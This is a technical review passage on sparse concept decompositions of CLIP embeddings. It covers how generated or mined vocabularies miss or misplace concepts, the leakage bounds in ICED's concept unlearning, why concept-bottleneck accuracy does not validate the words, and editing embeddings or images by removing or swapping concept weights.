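When the vocabulary lacks a word for something in an image, a neighbouring word can pick up part of the missing content. Suppose a centred image embedding is 0.8 dog + 0.6 frisbee, with the two directions at right angles. The vocabulary lacks "frisbee" but contains "dog" and "plate", and "plate" is at right angles to "dog" and has a cosine of 0.7 with "frisbee". With λ = 0.1 in SpLiCE's formula, "dog" gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and "plate" gets 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.32, although there is no plate in the picture. The "plate" atom accounts for 0.7 × 0.32 ≈ 0.22 of the 0.6 in the frisbee direction,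 or about 37%, and the other 63% stays in the residual. If the nearest word had a cosine below 1/6 with "frisbee", its weight would be zero and all the frisbee content would stay in the residual.

Mined lists have the same problem. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* used words from ImageNet captions to describe whole classes of images. "Casio g", apparently part of a watch's name, was among the strongest concepts for cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes. The list for oscilloscopes also included "ultrasound" and "heartbeat".

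For unlearning, the worst omission is the target itself. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how much of the target can survive when its atoms are deleted. Let p be the text vector of the target, of length one, and let w_R be the weights of the remaining atoms. Each remaining atom has a cosine with p of at most β in absolute value, and the residual r has a length of at most ε. After the deletion, the embedding's similarity to the target satisfies

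|p·(C_R w_R + r)| ≤ β‖w_R‖₁ + ε.

The first term limits the contribution of the other words, and the second limits that of the residual. But ε is large in practice. At the average cosine of 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues measured for SpLiCE, the residual has a length of at least √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.81. After centring, an image and its own caption typically have a cosine of about 0.32, so a bound of 0.81 allows the target to remain in full.

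The solver's optimality conditions give a tighter limit, but only for targets in the dictionary. At ICED's setting, no atom can have a dot product above 0.175 with the residual, so the residual can contain at most that much of a listed target. This is still more than half of 0.32.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model, whether each concept on an expert's list was present in an image. Its average recall was 0.66 on bird photographs and 0.13 on simple computer-generated shapes, where 1 would mean that it missed nothing. Newer models would probably do better, but ICED's task is also harder, because its model has to generate the concepts itself instead of checking for listed ones.

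In the second study, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained layers on top of CLIP to score named concepts in images and texts. A language model wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and an object detector looked for only those concepts in the class's images. People then checked some of the concepts that the trained model scored highly but that were not on the list for the image's class, and judged 72.9% of them to be visible. The sample included only high-scoring concepts, so it doesn't give the overall rate of omission, but it confirms that a list written for one class misses things that appear in its images.

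### Phrases that describe nothing visible

Language models also add phrases for things that no photograph could show. Debole and colleagues collected examples from the published bird vocabularies of three concept bottleneck methods, including "loud, rasping voice", "a loud, melodious song", "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse", and a statement that something is named after the painter Grandma Moses.

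The phrases about sound arise because a language model given only a bird's name draws on what people have written about the bird, and field guides describe songs as well as feathers. These phrases also pass the usual filters, which Shi and colleagues take from an earlier method, Label-free CBM. The filters remove phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name, or too similar to another phrase. "Loud, rasping voice" has only 19 characters, and none of the filters tests whether a phrase describes something visible. ICED could not use the class-name filter unchanged, because it would delete the name of the target.

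CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for any phrase, whether or not it describes something visible. If the vector for "loud, rasping voice" points towards images of crows, the phrase can get a positive weight on a photograph of a crow and reduce the weight of a visible feature such as "black wing". A later edit to "black wing" would then miss some of the content it was meant to remove. If the vector points away from all the images, the phrase gets no weight and does little harm beyond slightly shifting the vocabulary's mean.

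Debole and colleagues show with examples that the fault occurs, but they give no count, so its frequency is unknown. Its effect on sparse weights is an inference. The fault may be rarer in ICED because a model given a photograph is less likely to write about birdsong. The model could still add things that are likely but not visible, such as "passengers" for an aeroplane with dark windows. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy descriptions can make the decomposition less precise.

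### Words that CLIP's text encoder misplaces

Sometimes the language model produces the right word but the text encoder encodes a different meaning. The best examples are in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025), which maps the features of an ordinary image classifier into a text encoder's space and compares them with 20,000 common English words. For the class "drake", a male duck, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the encoder associated "drake" with the musician. For "African grey", a parrot, they included "Ethiopian", "Tanzania" and "purple".

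This encoder was not CLIP's, but Sammani and colleagues report that CLIP-based methods have the same problem. They consider it minor because the wrong associations made up only about 0.01% of the prediction score. But their classifier adds up contributions from thousands of words, and one wrong word matters much more in a sparse list of ten.

In ICED, the language model might recognise the duck and correctly write "drake", while CLIP's vector for the word points towards music. The decomposition would then assign the duck content to other words or the residual, as if "drake" were missing. This is harder to notice than a missing word because "drake" is on the list. To check for it, one could compare a word's vector with the average embedding of the images for which the language model wrote that word, after centring both. A low cosine would suggest replacing the word with a longer phrase, such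 as "drake, a male duck".

Sammani and colleagues found this problem much less severe with a list of concepts written for ImageNet, probably because a list without words like "Rihanna" has fewer wrong words to match.

Problems with abstract and relational concepts are harder to fix. A multimodal language model can write "a dog chasing a man" as a single concept, but if CLIP largely ignores word order, deleting that concept would also remove much of "a man chasing a dog". Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may fail when the target is highly abstract, relational or poorly captured by text. Their experiments remove classes of objects and animals, so they don't test these harder cases.

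In one example with an abstract word, Shi and colleagues used SpLiCE's mined vocabulary to search for an image of "something broken". The strongest concepts for the text included "car crash", "broken heart" and "landfill". Those for the retrieved image were "landfill", "usb port" and "vintage camera", which are objects rather than the property they share. They attribute such failures partly to the object detector that supplied their training labels, so the vocabulary may not be the main cause.

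### Lists that suit only some images

In one of ICED's experiments, CLIP is edited to forget marmosets but should still recognise pandas. A vocabulary written from marmoset photographs would probably not include "panda" or "bamboo", so it would describe a panda with the closest words it has, perhaps "fur" and "branch". If the edit damaged CLIP's representation of pandas, the weights on those words might hardly change. The vocabulary that guides the edit is therefore unsuitable for checking its side effects, and Lin and colleagues use classification and image retrieval instead.

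This is an inference about ICED, but elsewhere a vocabulary that doesn't suit the images has measurably reduced performance. Shi and colleagues trained one version of their model with SpLiCE's 15,000 words and tested it on new datasets. It scored 95.3% on the ten common classes of CIFAR-10, close to CLIP's 96.2%, but 36.3% on bird species, compared with CLIP's 62.3%. They suggest that missing bird attributes may be part of the reason. Another version, trained on bird photographs with 370 bird concepts, scored 75.0%, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. The gap shrank from 26 points to 9.5, although some of the improvement must come from the training.

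### Lists that change from run to run

A language model also writes a different list each time. Shi and colleagues measured this by generating a vocabulary for CIFAR-100 five times with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older text-only model. For each class, they ran three prompts twice each, asking for important features, things commonly seen nearby, and broader categories. This gave an average of 26.42 different concepts per class, of which 17.49 remained after filtering.

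They then compared every pair of vocabularies. Two concepts counted as a match if their sentence embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75, and each concept could match only one other. The average overlap was 0.48, measured as the number of matches divided by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists together. For lists of equal length, this means about 65% of the concepts in one list have a counterpart in the other.

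The remaining third can affect the weights even if the image and the solver stay the same. If one run lists both "grass" and "lawn" and another lists only "grass", deleting "grass" would remove different amounts in the two runs. The experiment measured the overlap between lists, not this effect, and a multimodal model that sees the images may be more consistent. Combining several runs would recover some of the missing words but would also add more near-synonyms. Publishing the final list would at least let other researchers repeat the edit.

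### How generated lists compare with mined ones

These faults don't prove that a mined list is better, because mined lists have omissions and misplaced words too. Two papers compare the alternatives. Sammani and colleagues tested 20,000 common English words against a language model's list on four image classifiers. The GRACE paper compared 700 words from the captions of first-person videos with 414 concepts from GPT-5.4. The prompt asked GPT-5.4 for an exhaustive list of what might appear in videos of human activities, but included no videos.

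| Test | Common or mined words | Language model's list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, Swinv2-Base | 82.60 | 80.34 | −2.26 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ConvNeXt-Base | 82.80 | 80.24 | −2.56 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ConvNeXtV2-B | 86.40 | 84.03 | −2.37 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ViT-B/16 | 79.30 | 76.37 | −2.93 |
| EgoMCQ accuracy, clips from the same video | 35.43 | 34.76 | −0.67 |
| EgoMCQ accuracy, clips from different videos | 81.35 | 80.28 | −1.07 |
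| ConVisBench, rank correlation with human ratings × 100 | 51.0 | 52.3 | +1.3 |

The ImageNet results favour common words by two to three points, and Bhalla and colleagues' test of an earlier vocabulary pointed the same way. But list length may explain part of the difference. Sammani and colleagues compute the class scores as

f CᵀC Uᵀ,

where f is the mapped image vector, C has one concept vector per row and U has one class vector per row. The original classifier's scores are f Uᵀ. If CᵀC is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two rank the classes identically, whatever the concepts mean. This happens when the concept vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Even 20,000 random vectors would come close, because their encoder's space has only 384 dimensions. A long, varied list therefore has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its words. Generated lists tend to be shorter; the one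 that Shi and colleagues use for ImageNet has 4,751 concepts.

Vocabulary length also matters in the GRACE comparison. The correlation with human ratings was 56.3 with 2,139 mined words. When the GRACE paper cut that list to 343 words chosen to preserve most of its variety, the correlation fell to 51.4, slightly below the 52.3 for GPT-5.4's list of 414 concepts. The generated list did well for its length, especially since the mined words came from the captions of the training videos. However, GRACE learns a new mapping for each vocabulary, which may compensate for badly placed words in a way that a solver working on one image at a time with fixed atoms cannot.

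Neither comparison settles which source of words is better for ICED, because ICED uses sparse weights, a model that sees the images, and a vocabulary meant for unlearning. A direct test would keep the method and vocabulary size fixed and vary only the source of the words.

### Why high accuracy does not validate the words

Most of these comparisons rely on accuracy, which can be high even when the words are meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained concept bottleneck models on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. One model used random strings such as "yeoxs" as its concepts, and another used words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. Both were over 85% accurate.

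The explanation takes two lines of algebra. Let f be the image's feature vector, with d numbers. The concept layer is a matrix W_c that turns f into K concept scores, and the classifier is a matrix W_f that turns those scores into class scores:

class scores = W_f(W_c f) = (W_f W_c)f = Wf.

The two layers are equivalent to a single matrix W applied directly to the features. With enough concepts, any linear classifier W can also be written as two such layers. If W_c has rank d, which requires K ≥ d, some matrix W_c⁺ satisfies W_c⁺W_c = I, so setting W_f = W W_c⁺ gives W_f W_c = W. The bottleneck can therefore reproduce the best linear classifier on the original features, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues had enough concepts for this, since they used 2,500 random strings with a network whose feature vectors have 2,048 numbers.

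Putting a ReLU between two linear layers in the part of the network that computes the concept scores prevents the collapse, because the matrices no longer combine into one. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy from roughly 85% to 60%. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so even with the ReLU, the model was still using a lot of information from meaningless names.

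The sparse nonnegative weights in SpLiCE and ICED do not collapse in the same way. If S is the set of atoms with positive weights for an image, SpLiCE's solution is

w_S = (C_SᵀC_S)⁻¹(C_Sᵀz − λ1),

where 1 is a vector of ones. The formula is linear in z apart from a constant, but S changes from image to image. No single matrix therefore converts every embedding into its weights.

Accuracy can still be misleading, whether the penalty is low or high. With a low penalty, as in SpLiCE's 512-concept lists, the predictions approach CLIP's whatever the words are. With a high penalty, the short list can still identify the class even if its words are meaningless. A list of ten words can carry about 116 bits, since there are about 10³⁵ possible lists, and identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. Similar images tend to get similar lists, so a trained classifier could learn that "yeoxs"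 and "gsankm" together usually indicate a cat.

Zero-shot accuracy with a short list is a stricter test because there is no classifier to learn such a code. The rebuilt embedding itself has to point towards the right class name, and Bhalla and colleagues found that words did better than random vectors on this test. Limiting how many concepts a trained classifier can use also makes the test stricter. Shi and colleagues report that LaBo, another concept bottleneck method, was 24.27% accurate on ImageNet when each prediction used about five concepts. Sammani and colleagues report 68.9% for LaBo without that limit, using the same CLIP model but a different concept list.

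WaffleCLIP found an earlier sign of the problem in 2023. It replaced a language model's descriptions of each class with random words and characters, and zero-shot accuracy stayed similar.

A model can use words incorrectly even when an expert chose them. Debole and colleagues gave several methods the same expert concepts for images of simple shapes. Label-free CBM scored 0.96 for predicting the label but only 0.31 for recognising the concepts, while a model trained on expert annotations scored 0.99 on both. The gap is clear, but the 0.31 is hard to interpret because random guessing would score 0.5 on the usual version of the concept measure.

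Overall accuracy can also hide changes to individual predictions. Shi and colleagues removed every concept that was not on the list for an image's true class. In one version of their model, accuracy fell only from 81.44% to 80.86%, but 30.63% of the predictions changed.

### Ways to check or repair a list

Tapli and colleagues recommend testing each method with both relevant and irrelevant concepts. For ICED, one could keep the target's name and replace the other generated phrases with the same number of unrelated ones. If forgetting and retention stayed the same, the experiment would provide no evidence that the other generated phrases mattered.

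They also propose an entropy score that evaluates a vocabulary before any training:

1. Compute the cosine between an image and every concept, then standardise the results using the mean and standard deviation from the training data.
2. Keep the 100 highest values and turn them into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ with a softmax.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and average it over the images.

A low score means that a few concepts stand out for each image. The score reaches its maximum, log 100 ≈ 4.605, when all 100 concepts are equally strong. The results depend heavily on which vision-language model supplies the cosines, as a comparison of CLIP with a model called SAIL shows.

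| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP | Places365, SAIL | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 | 3.077 | 4.482 |
| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 | 4.505 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 | 4.566 | 4.557 |

The score clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts for SAIL but not for CLIP, although Tapli and colleagues conclude that it does so across models. With CLIP, Roman law terms scored better than bird attributes on birds and better than scene concepts on Places365, and they practically tied with the relevant concepts on ImageNet100. The score did detect random strings, but a language model is more likely to write a real but irrelevant phrase than a random string.

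They also used the score to clean a list in which a quarter of the entries were random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed with the help of the score and 13.7% of those removed at random. Random removal should average 25%, so these figures are hard to interpret. The score also cannot directly detect a missing concept, because it uses only the concepts on the list.

PCBM-ReD (AAAI 2026) addresses omissions by first finding directions in the image encoder's representations and only then having a multimodal language model name them. Content can therefore get its own direction even if the language model would never have mentioned it. But the language model can still misname a direction, and high classification accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

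For a list that already exists, the residual on held-out images offers a way to look for missing words. This is a proposal based on the bound above, not an established test:

1. Split the forget set in two and have the language model write the vocabulary from the first half only.
2. Decompose both halves and refit the selected atoms without the penalty. If the fit is clearly worse on the second half, the list is too specific to the images it came from.
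3. Average the residuals of the second half. Content that differs from image to image largely cancels out, while a missing concept that many images share does not. The words in a large mined list that are closest to this average are candidates for the vocabulary.
4. Take the dot product of each residual with the target's text vector. Values well above zero suggest that the list doesn't capture all of the target.

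A short residual does not by itself show that a vocabulary describes the images well, because random vectors can fit the embeddings as closely as words do. The average residual can contain visual style as well as objects missing from the vocabulary. For example, ICED enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels wide before encoding them, so the content they share outside the vocabulary may be mostly blur.

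## Editing by removing concept weights

The simplest way to remove a concept is to set its weight to zero in each image's list of concept weights. This leaves CLIP unchanged, requires no training, and is easy to undo.

### The edit, step by step

1. Solve for the image's concept weights w.
2. Choose the set T of words to remove: the target's name, its synonyms, and any other words that carry the same content.
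3. Set the weight of every word in T to zero and leave the other weights alone.
4. Build the new embedding, add back the image mean and scale the result to length one.

The second step matters most, and it has no standard rule. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues removed four chosen words and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Lin and colleagues remove the target and its synonyms but don't explain how they find the synonyms. Solving again without the chosen words, as in the earlier example with "grass" and "lawn", reveals neighbours that also need deleting. But the new embedding has to be built from the first solution, because the second solution restores much of the target through those neighbours.

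ICED's formula contains an error. Lin and colleagues define a mask m that is 0 for the target words but multiply the weights by 1 − m, which would keep the target words' weights and delete all the others. The formula works if m is 1 for the target words.

### Keeping or discarding the residual

There are two ways to build the new vector. One adds up the remaining words and discards the residual:

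z_new = Σ wⱼcⱼ, over the words j not in T.

The other subtracts the deleted words from the original embedding, which keeps the residual:

z_new = z − Σ wⱼcⱼ, over the words j in T.

The earlier picture of a dog with a frisbee shows the difference. Its embedding was 0.8 dog + 0.6 frisbee, but the vocabulary didn't include "frisbee", so the solver gave weights of 0.7 to "dog" and 0.32 to "plate". The table shows the result of deleting "dog", with each vector scaled to length one before taking the cosines.

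| Embedding | Vector before scaling | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "frisbee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 dog + 0.6 frisbee | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Residual discarded | 0.32 plate | 0 | 0.70 |
| Residual kept | 0.1 dog + 0.6 frisbee | 0.16 | 0.99 |

Discarding the residual removes the dog completely and leaves only named concepts, but the edited embedding then represents a plate, which was not in the picture, instead of the frisbee. Keeping the residual preserves the frisbee but also leaves a trace of the dog.

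That trace equals λ because each selected atom's dot product with the residual is exactly λ. Refitting the selected atoms without the penalty before deleting any of them removes the trace, but it doesn't remove target content that the vocabulary has no word for.

SpLiCE discards the residual, and this alone can lower accuracy considerably. The effect of deleting a concept weight is therefore the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions. Comparing the edited reconstruction with CLIP's embedding would count the reconstruction error as part of the edit's effect.

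### The same edit inside a linear classifier

A linear classifier that reads the concept weights computes a score for each class k:

s_k = b_k + Σⱼ V_kj wⱼ.

Word j affects the classifier's output only through the product V_kj wⱼ, so zeroing wⱼ in every image is equivalent to zeroing column j of V. This holds only while the rest of V stays fixed. A classifier retrained after the deletion can learn to rely on "lens" instead of "glasses".

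Zero-shot classification nearly fits the same form. If t_k is the text embedding of class k and μ is the image mean, then

t_k·(Cw + μ) = t_k·μ + Σⱼ (t_k·cⱼ) wⱼ,

which is a linear classifier with V_kj = t_k·cⱼ. Scaling the final embedding to length one divides every class score by the same number, so the ranking is unaffected. But if one also scales Cw to length one before adding the mean, as Bhalla and colleagues describe, the equivalence breaks down. Deleting one word changes the length of Cw, and the scaling then increases or decreases the contribution of all the others.

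### Removing "glasses" from photographs of faces

Bhalla and colleagues tested both forms of the edit on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as gender and glasses. They set the weights on "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero, then measured how well classifiers could still recognise glasses and gender.

| Classifier | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
|---|---|---|
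| Zero-shot, original CLIP embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the deletion | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear classifier on SpLiCE weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear classifier after the deletion | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit is selective. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 19 points for glasses and 1 point for gender, while the linear classifier's accuracy fell by 29 and 4 points. The 4-point drop isn't necessarily damage, because the classifier may have used glasses as a clue to gender if men in the photographs wear them more often than women.

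The results are weaker evidence that the edit removed the information about glasses. Bhalla and colleagues don't report the share of test faces with glasses, but if it was half, the zero-shot accuracy of 0.69 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Other words, such as "sunglasses", may still have carried some of the information.

The linear classifier's 0.59 is closer to chance, but the way it was trained may make the removal look more complete than it was. Bhalla and colleagues used an ℓ₁ penalty, which favours classifiers that use few words. When several words carry the same information, such a classifier tends to rely on one or two and give the rest little or no weight. Deleting the words it relies on then greatly reduces its performance, even if the remaining words would have been enough to recognise the glasses. A new classifier trained on the edited weights might do much better.

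Gender was also the only other attribute tested, and it is fairly easy to preserve because few words about eyewear are strongly associated with gender. Hats, make-up or age would have been harder to preserve.

### Removing the background from photographs of birds

Even partial removal can help when the aim is to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. The Waterbirds dataset, made for studying this problem, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A classifier can therefore do well in training by using the background, but it will then misclassify waterbirds on land.

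SpLiCE's weights revealed the clue. "Bamboo" had the largest average weight of any word in the training images of landbirds, at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 in those of waterbirds. In the test images, where the backgrounds are more balanced, its average was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

Bhalla and colleagues deleted the concepts "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and the two-word phrases containing "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the classifier had been using those concepts, because we would expect a larger loss on landbirds if the edit had only made it answer "waterbird" more often.

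The classifier still got 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong, so either other words still encoded the background or the birds themselves were hard to tell apart. Bhalla and colleagues report no results for birds on water. Since they deleted only words about land, words such as "lake" could still mislead the classifier about a landbird on water.

Neither experiment includes a control that deletes random words of similar total weight. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, ran such a control for a different edit. They zeroed the vectors inside CLIP's image encoder that their method identified as representing written text. After they printed "ocean" across pictures of forests, CLIP recognised 1% of the pictures as forest. Removing the text vectors raised this to 98%, while removing random vectors raised it to 17%, so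 most of the recovery came from choosing the right vectors. The same kind of control would be just as informative for concept weights.

### ICED's selectivity theorem

Lin and colleagues prove when a deletion will be selective. They split the dictionary into the target atoms C_T and the remaining atoms C_R, all of length one, and write the centred embedding as

h = C_T w_T + C_R w_R + r,

where the weights are nonnegative and the residual r has a length of at most ε. The edit removes the first term and keeps the residual, so the edited vector is h̃ = C_R w_R + r, and the change is h − h̃ = C_T w_T.

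The theorem compares these vectors with two text queries of length one: p_T for the target, such as "airplane", and p_R for something else, such as "ship". It uses three constants:

- Every target atom has a cosine of at least α with p_T.
- Every target atom has a cosine of at most η, in absolute value, with p_R.
- Every remaining atom has a cosine of at most β, in absolute value, with p_T.

The fall in the target's score is p_T·(C_T w_T), which is the sum of each target weight multiplied by that atom's cosine with p_T. No weight is negative and no cosine is below α, so the sum is at least α times the total target weight:

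p_T·h − p_T·h̃ ≥ α‖w_T‖₁.

The same argument with p_R limits the side effects. Each target atom can change the other query's score by at most η times its weight, so

|p_R·h − p_R·h̃| ≤ η‖w_T‖₁.

The third result is the leakage bound given earlier. After the edit, the remaining atoms contribute at most β times their total weight to the target's score, and the residual contributes at most its own length:

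|p_T·h̃| ≤ β‖w_R‖₁ + ε.

Suppose the target words have a total weight of 0.4 and α is 0.7. The score for "airplane" then falls by at least 0.28. The score for "ship" changes by at most 0.04 if its η is 0.1, but the score for "airport" could change by as much as 0.2 if its η is 0.5. The theorem therefore gives little protection to concepts close to the target, where precision matters most.

Adding synonyms to the target set involves a trade-off. Leaving "jet" among the remaining words raises β and therefore the possible leakage. Moving it to the target set can lower β, but it may also lower α, which depends on the weakest target word, and raise η for related queries such as "airport".

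The theorem also leaves out the final scaling to length one. In the table above, "dog" and "frisbee" are perpendicular, so η is 0 and deleting "dog" should leave the frisbee score unchanged. The score stays at 0.6 before scaling but rises to 0.99 afterward, because deleting "dog" shortened the vector.

### How little the leakage bound promises

Only the leakage bound depends on the residual, and SpLiCE's residuals are too long for the bound to be useful, as calculated earlier. It would be too loose even with a much closer fit. A unit-length embedding whose cosine with its reconstruction is 0.8 has a residual of length at least √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the bound would still be well above 0.32, the typical cosine between a centred image and its own caption.

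| Cosine between embedding and reconstruction | Shortest possible residual |
|---|---|
| 0.58 (SpLiCE, larger CLIP model) | 0.81 |
| 0.69 (SpLiCE, smaller CLIP model) | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.9995 | 0.03 |

The two SpLiCE cosines are averages that Gordon and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet classes. The cosine would have to be about 0.9995 to limit leakage to a tenth of a typical caption score. A short list of words achieves a much lower cosine than that.

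The actual residual is usually longer than these minimum values because the penalty shrinks the weights. In the earlier example of a dog on grass, λ = 0.3 gave a cosine of 0.995, which would allow a residual as short as 0.10. The actual residual was 0.3 dog + 0.3 grass, with a length of 0.42.

The leakage may be small even when the bound is loose, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the whole residual points towards the target. A residual of length 0.6 in a random direction among 512 dimensions would typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 with the target. But the residual probably isn't random, since Zhao and colleagues found regular structure in much of what SpLiCE misses. Computing p_T·r for each image, as suggested earlier, is more informative than the bound. Lin and colleagues report no values for the residual or the three constants, and they acknowledge that ICED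 does not guarantee removing every trace.

Discarding the residual r lowers the leakage bound to β‖w_R‖₁ but raises the bound on side effects to η‖w_T‖₁ + ε, because the edit also removes r. In ICED, the theorem covers an edit that keeps the residual, but Lin and colleagues retrain the encoder to match an embedding that discards it, so the theorem doesn't describe the edit the encoder is trained to reproduce.

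### A dictionary with one direction per class

When content spreads over many words and a large residual, one remedy is to fit a dictionary that reconstructs embeddings closely and gives each concept its own direction. SCoCCA does this with canonical correlation analysis on image-text pairs. Gordon and colleagues then name the directions by comparing them with the average embedding of each ImageNet class. An assignment algorithm pairs each direction with one class to maximize total cosine similarity.

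To test deletion, they set the weight of an image's class to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and recorded how much a trained classifier's probability for that class fell. To test swapping, they moved the weight from the image's class to another class and recorded how much the new class's probability rose. The table gives the results for two sizes of CLIP.

| Method | Fall after deletion, larger model | Rise after swap, larger model | Fall after deletion, smaller model | Rise after swap, smaller model |
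|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| TCAV | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Varimax | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| K-means | 0.47 | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.39 |

TCAV finds each direction by training a classifier to separate images of a concept from other images. Varimax is the rotation method Zhao and colleagues used. K-means replaces each image with the centre of its nearest cluster.

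SCoCCA's lead over SpLiCE is large, but the comparison favours a dictionary with one direction per class. SpLiCE's vocabulary included the class names and 15,000 other words. Deleting "beagle" may leave "hound", "puppy" and "dog" in place, and the classifier can still use those to recognise the beagle. A fairer test would delete all the related words from SpLiCE's list.

The deletion measure also counts any loss from a poor reconstruction as successful deletion, because it subtracts the probability after the edit from the probability for the original embedding. This may have inflated the fall for TCAV, which was the largest, since its reconstructions had an average cosine of only 0.50 with the originals on the larger model. SCoCCA's cosine was 0.99, so reconstruction error contributed little to its result. For SpLiCE, deleting a single word may have an even smaller effect than the measured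 0.20.

Gordon and colleagues also checked whether a swap preserves the rest of the image. They removed the old class's direction from the original embedding and the new class's direction from the edited one, then measured the cosine similarity between the remainders. On the larger model, SCoCCA scored 0.76 and SpLiCE 0.70. K-means scored 0.74 even though it keeps nothing that distinguishes an image from others in its cluster, so a high score is poor evidence that an edit preserved the details of a picture.

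SCoCCA gains this control but loses the short list of nonnegative weights. It also needs labelled images to name a direction, so someone who wants to delete "glasses" would first have to collect photographs of people wearing them.

### Choosing the words that belong to a concept

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, give each concept a group of atoms instead of a single atom. They learn the groups from images with labels such as "animal" or "vehicle". During training, an image can use only the groups that match its labels, and all the weights are nonnegative. Different atoms in the "animal" group can then represent dogs and birds.

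SLiCS isolates a concept to search for similar images and doesn't test removal, but one of its comparisons groups words much as one might when choosing which synonyms to delete. Li and colleagues assigned each of SpLiCE's words to the nearest concept name by cosine similarity, then rebuilt an image's embedding from the words in one group. They used the rebuilt embedding to search COCO for other images with the same concept, and measured the average precision of the top 20 results.

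| Vector used for the search | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP embedding | 0.791 |
| SpLiCE, all words | 0.737 |
| SpLiCE, only the concept's words | 0.684 |
| SLiCS, only the concept's atoms | 0.929 |

Searching for animals using only the words near "animal" worked worse than using all the words. If those words had captured the animal content well, dropping the rest should have helped, so an edit that deletes only the words nearest to the target's name may miss much of the target. SLiCS benefits from labels, but a version that took its labels from CLIP's own zero-shot predictions still scored 0.871.

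The SLiCS search results don't carry over directly to deletion. Searches worked best when Li and colleagues fitted only one concept's atoms to the image. That fit also captures content the concept shares with others, such as the grass around a cow. This can help in a search, but subtracting the fit would remove some of the grass along with the cow.

### Replacing a concept to edit a picture

Concept weights can also control edits to the picture itself. Many image editors use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps under the guidance of a text embedding. To turn a cat into a dog, an editor can add the difference between the "dog" and "cat" vectors to the text embedding, multiplied by some strength. If the strength is too low, the cat remains. If it is too high, the edit damages the rest of the picture. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, use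 a sparse decomposition to choose the strength for each picture:

1. A multimodal language model looks at the picture and the requested edit and lists the relevant concepts, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting".
2. A language model writes about 30 descriptions of each concept. The average of their embeddings is the concept's atom.
3. A sparse solver writes the source vector as v = Dw + r, where D is the dictionary and the weights can be negative.
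4. The method replaces the "cat" atom in D with the "dog" atom, keeps all the weights, and adds back the residual. The result is v′ = D′w + r.

D and D′ differ in only one column, so the last step simplifies to

v′ = v + w_cat(d_dog − d_cat).

This is the ordinary edit with w_cat as its strength. Everything else in the decomposition cancels out, including the residual, so the method needs only a good estimate of one weight and can work even when the dictionary describes the picture poorly. In an example that adds "green", the estimated strength was 0.586 for an apple and 0.695 for a rose. At lower strengths the apple was not green enough, and at higher ones the image gradually degraded.

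Luo and colleagues tested the method on PIE-Bench, a standard set of image-editing tasks, with two existing editors. The first two measures in the table show how much the picture changed, in thousandths, so lower values are better. The third is the similarity between the edited region and the requested text, as measured by CLIP and given as a percentage.

| Editor | Source of the strength | Change in structure | Change in appearance (LPIPS) | Match with the request |
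|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2P-Zero | Fixed | 53.0 | 273.8 | 20.81 |
| P2P-Zero | Concept Lancet | 15.9 | 120.3 | 21.13 |
| InfEdit | Fixed | 27.2 | 136.6 | 22.04 |
| InfEdit | Concept Lancet, text embedding | 16.2 | 125.9 | 22.12 |
| InfEdit | Concept Lancet, diffusion score | 14.0 | 110.3 | 22.45 |

In the last row, the method decomposes the diffusion model's noise prediction instead of the text embedding. The main benefit throughout is less damage to the rest of the picture. Weaker edits could also reduce damage, but the edited pictures matched the request slightly better, so weaker edits alone don't explain the result.

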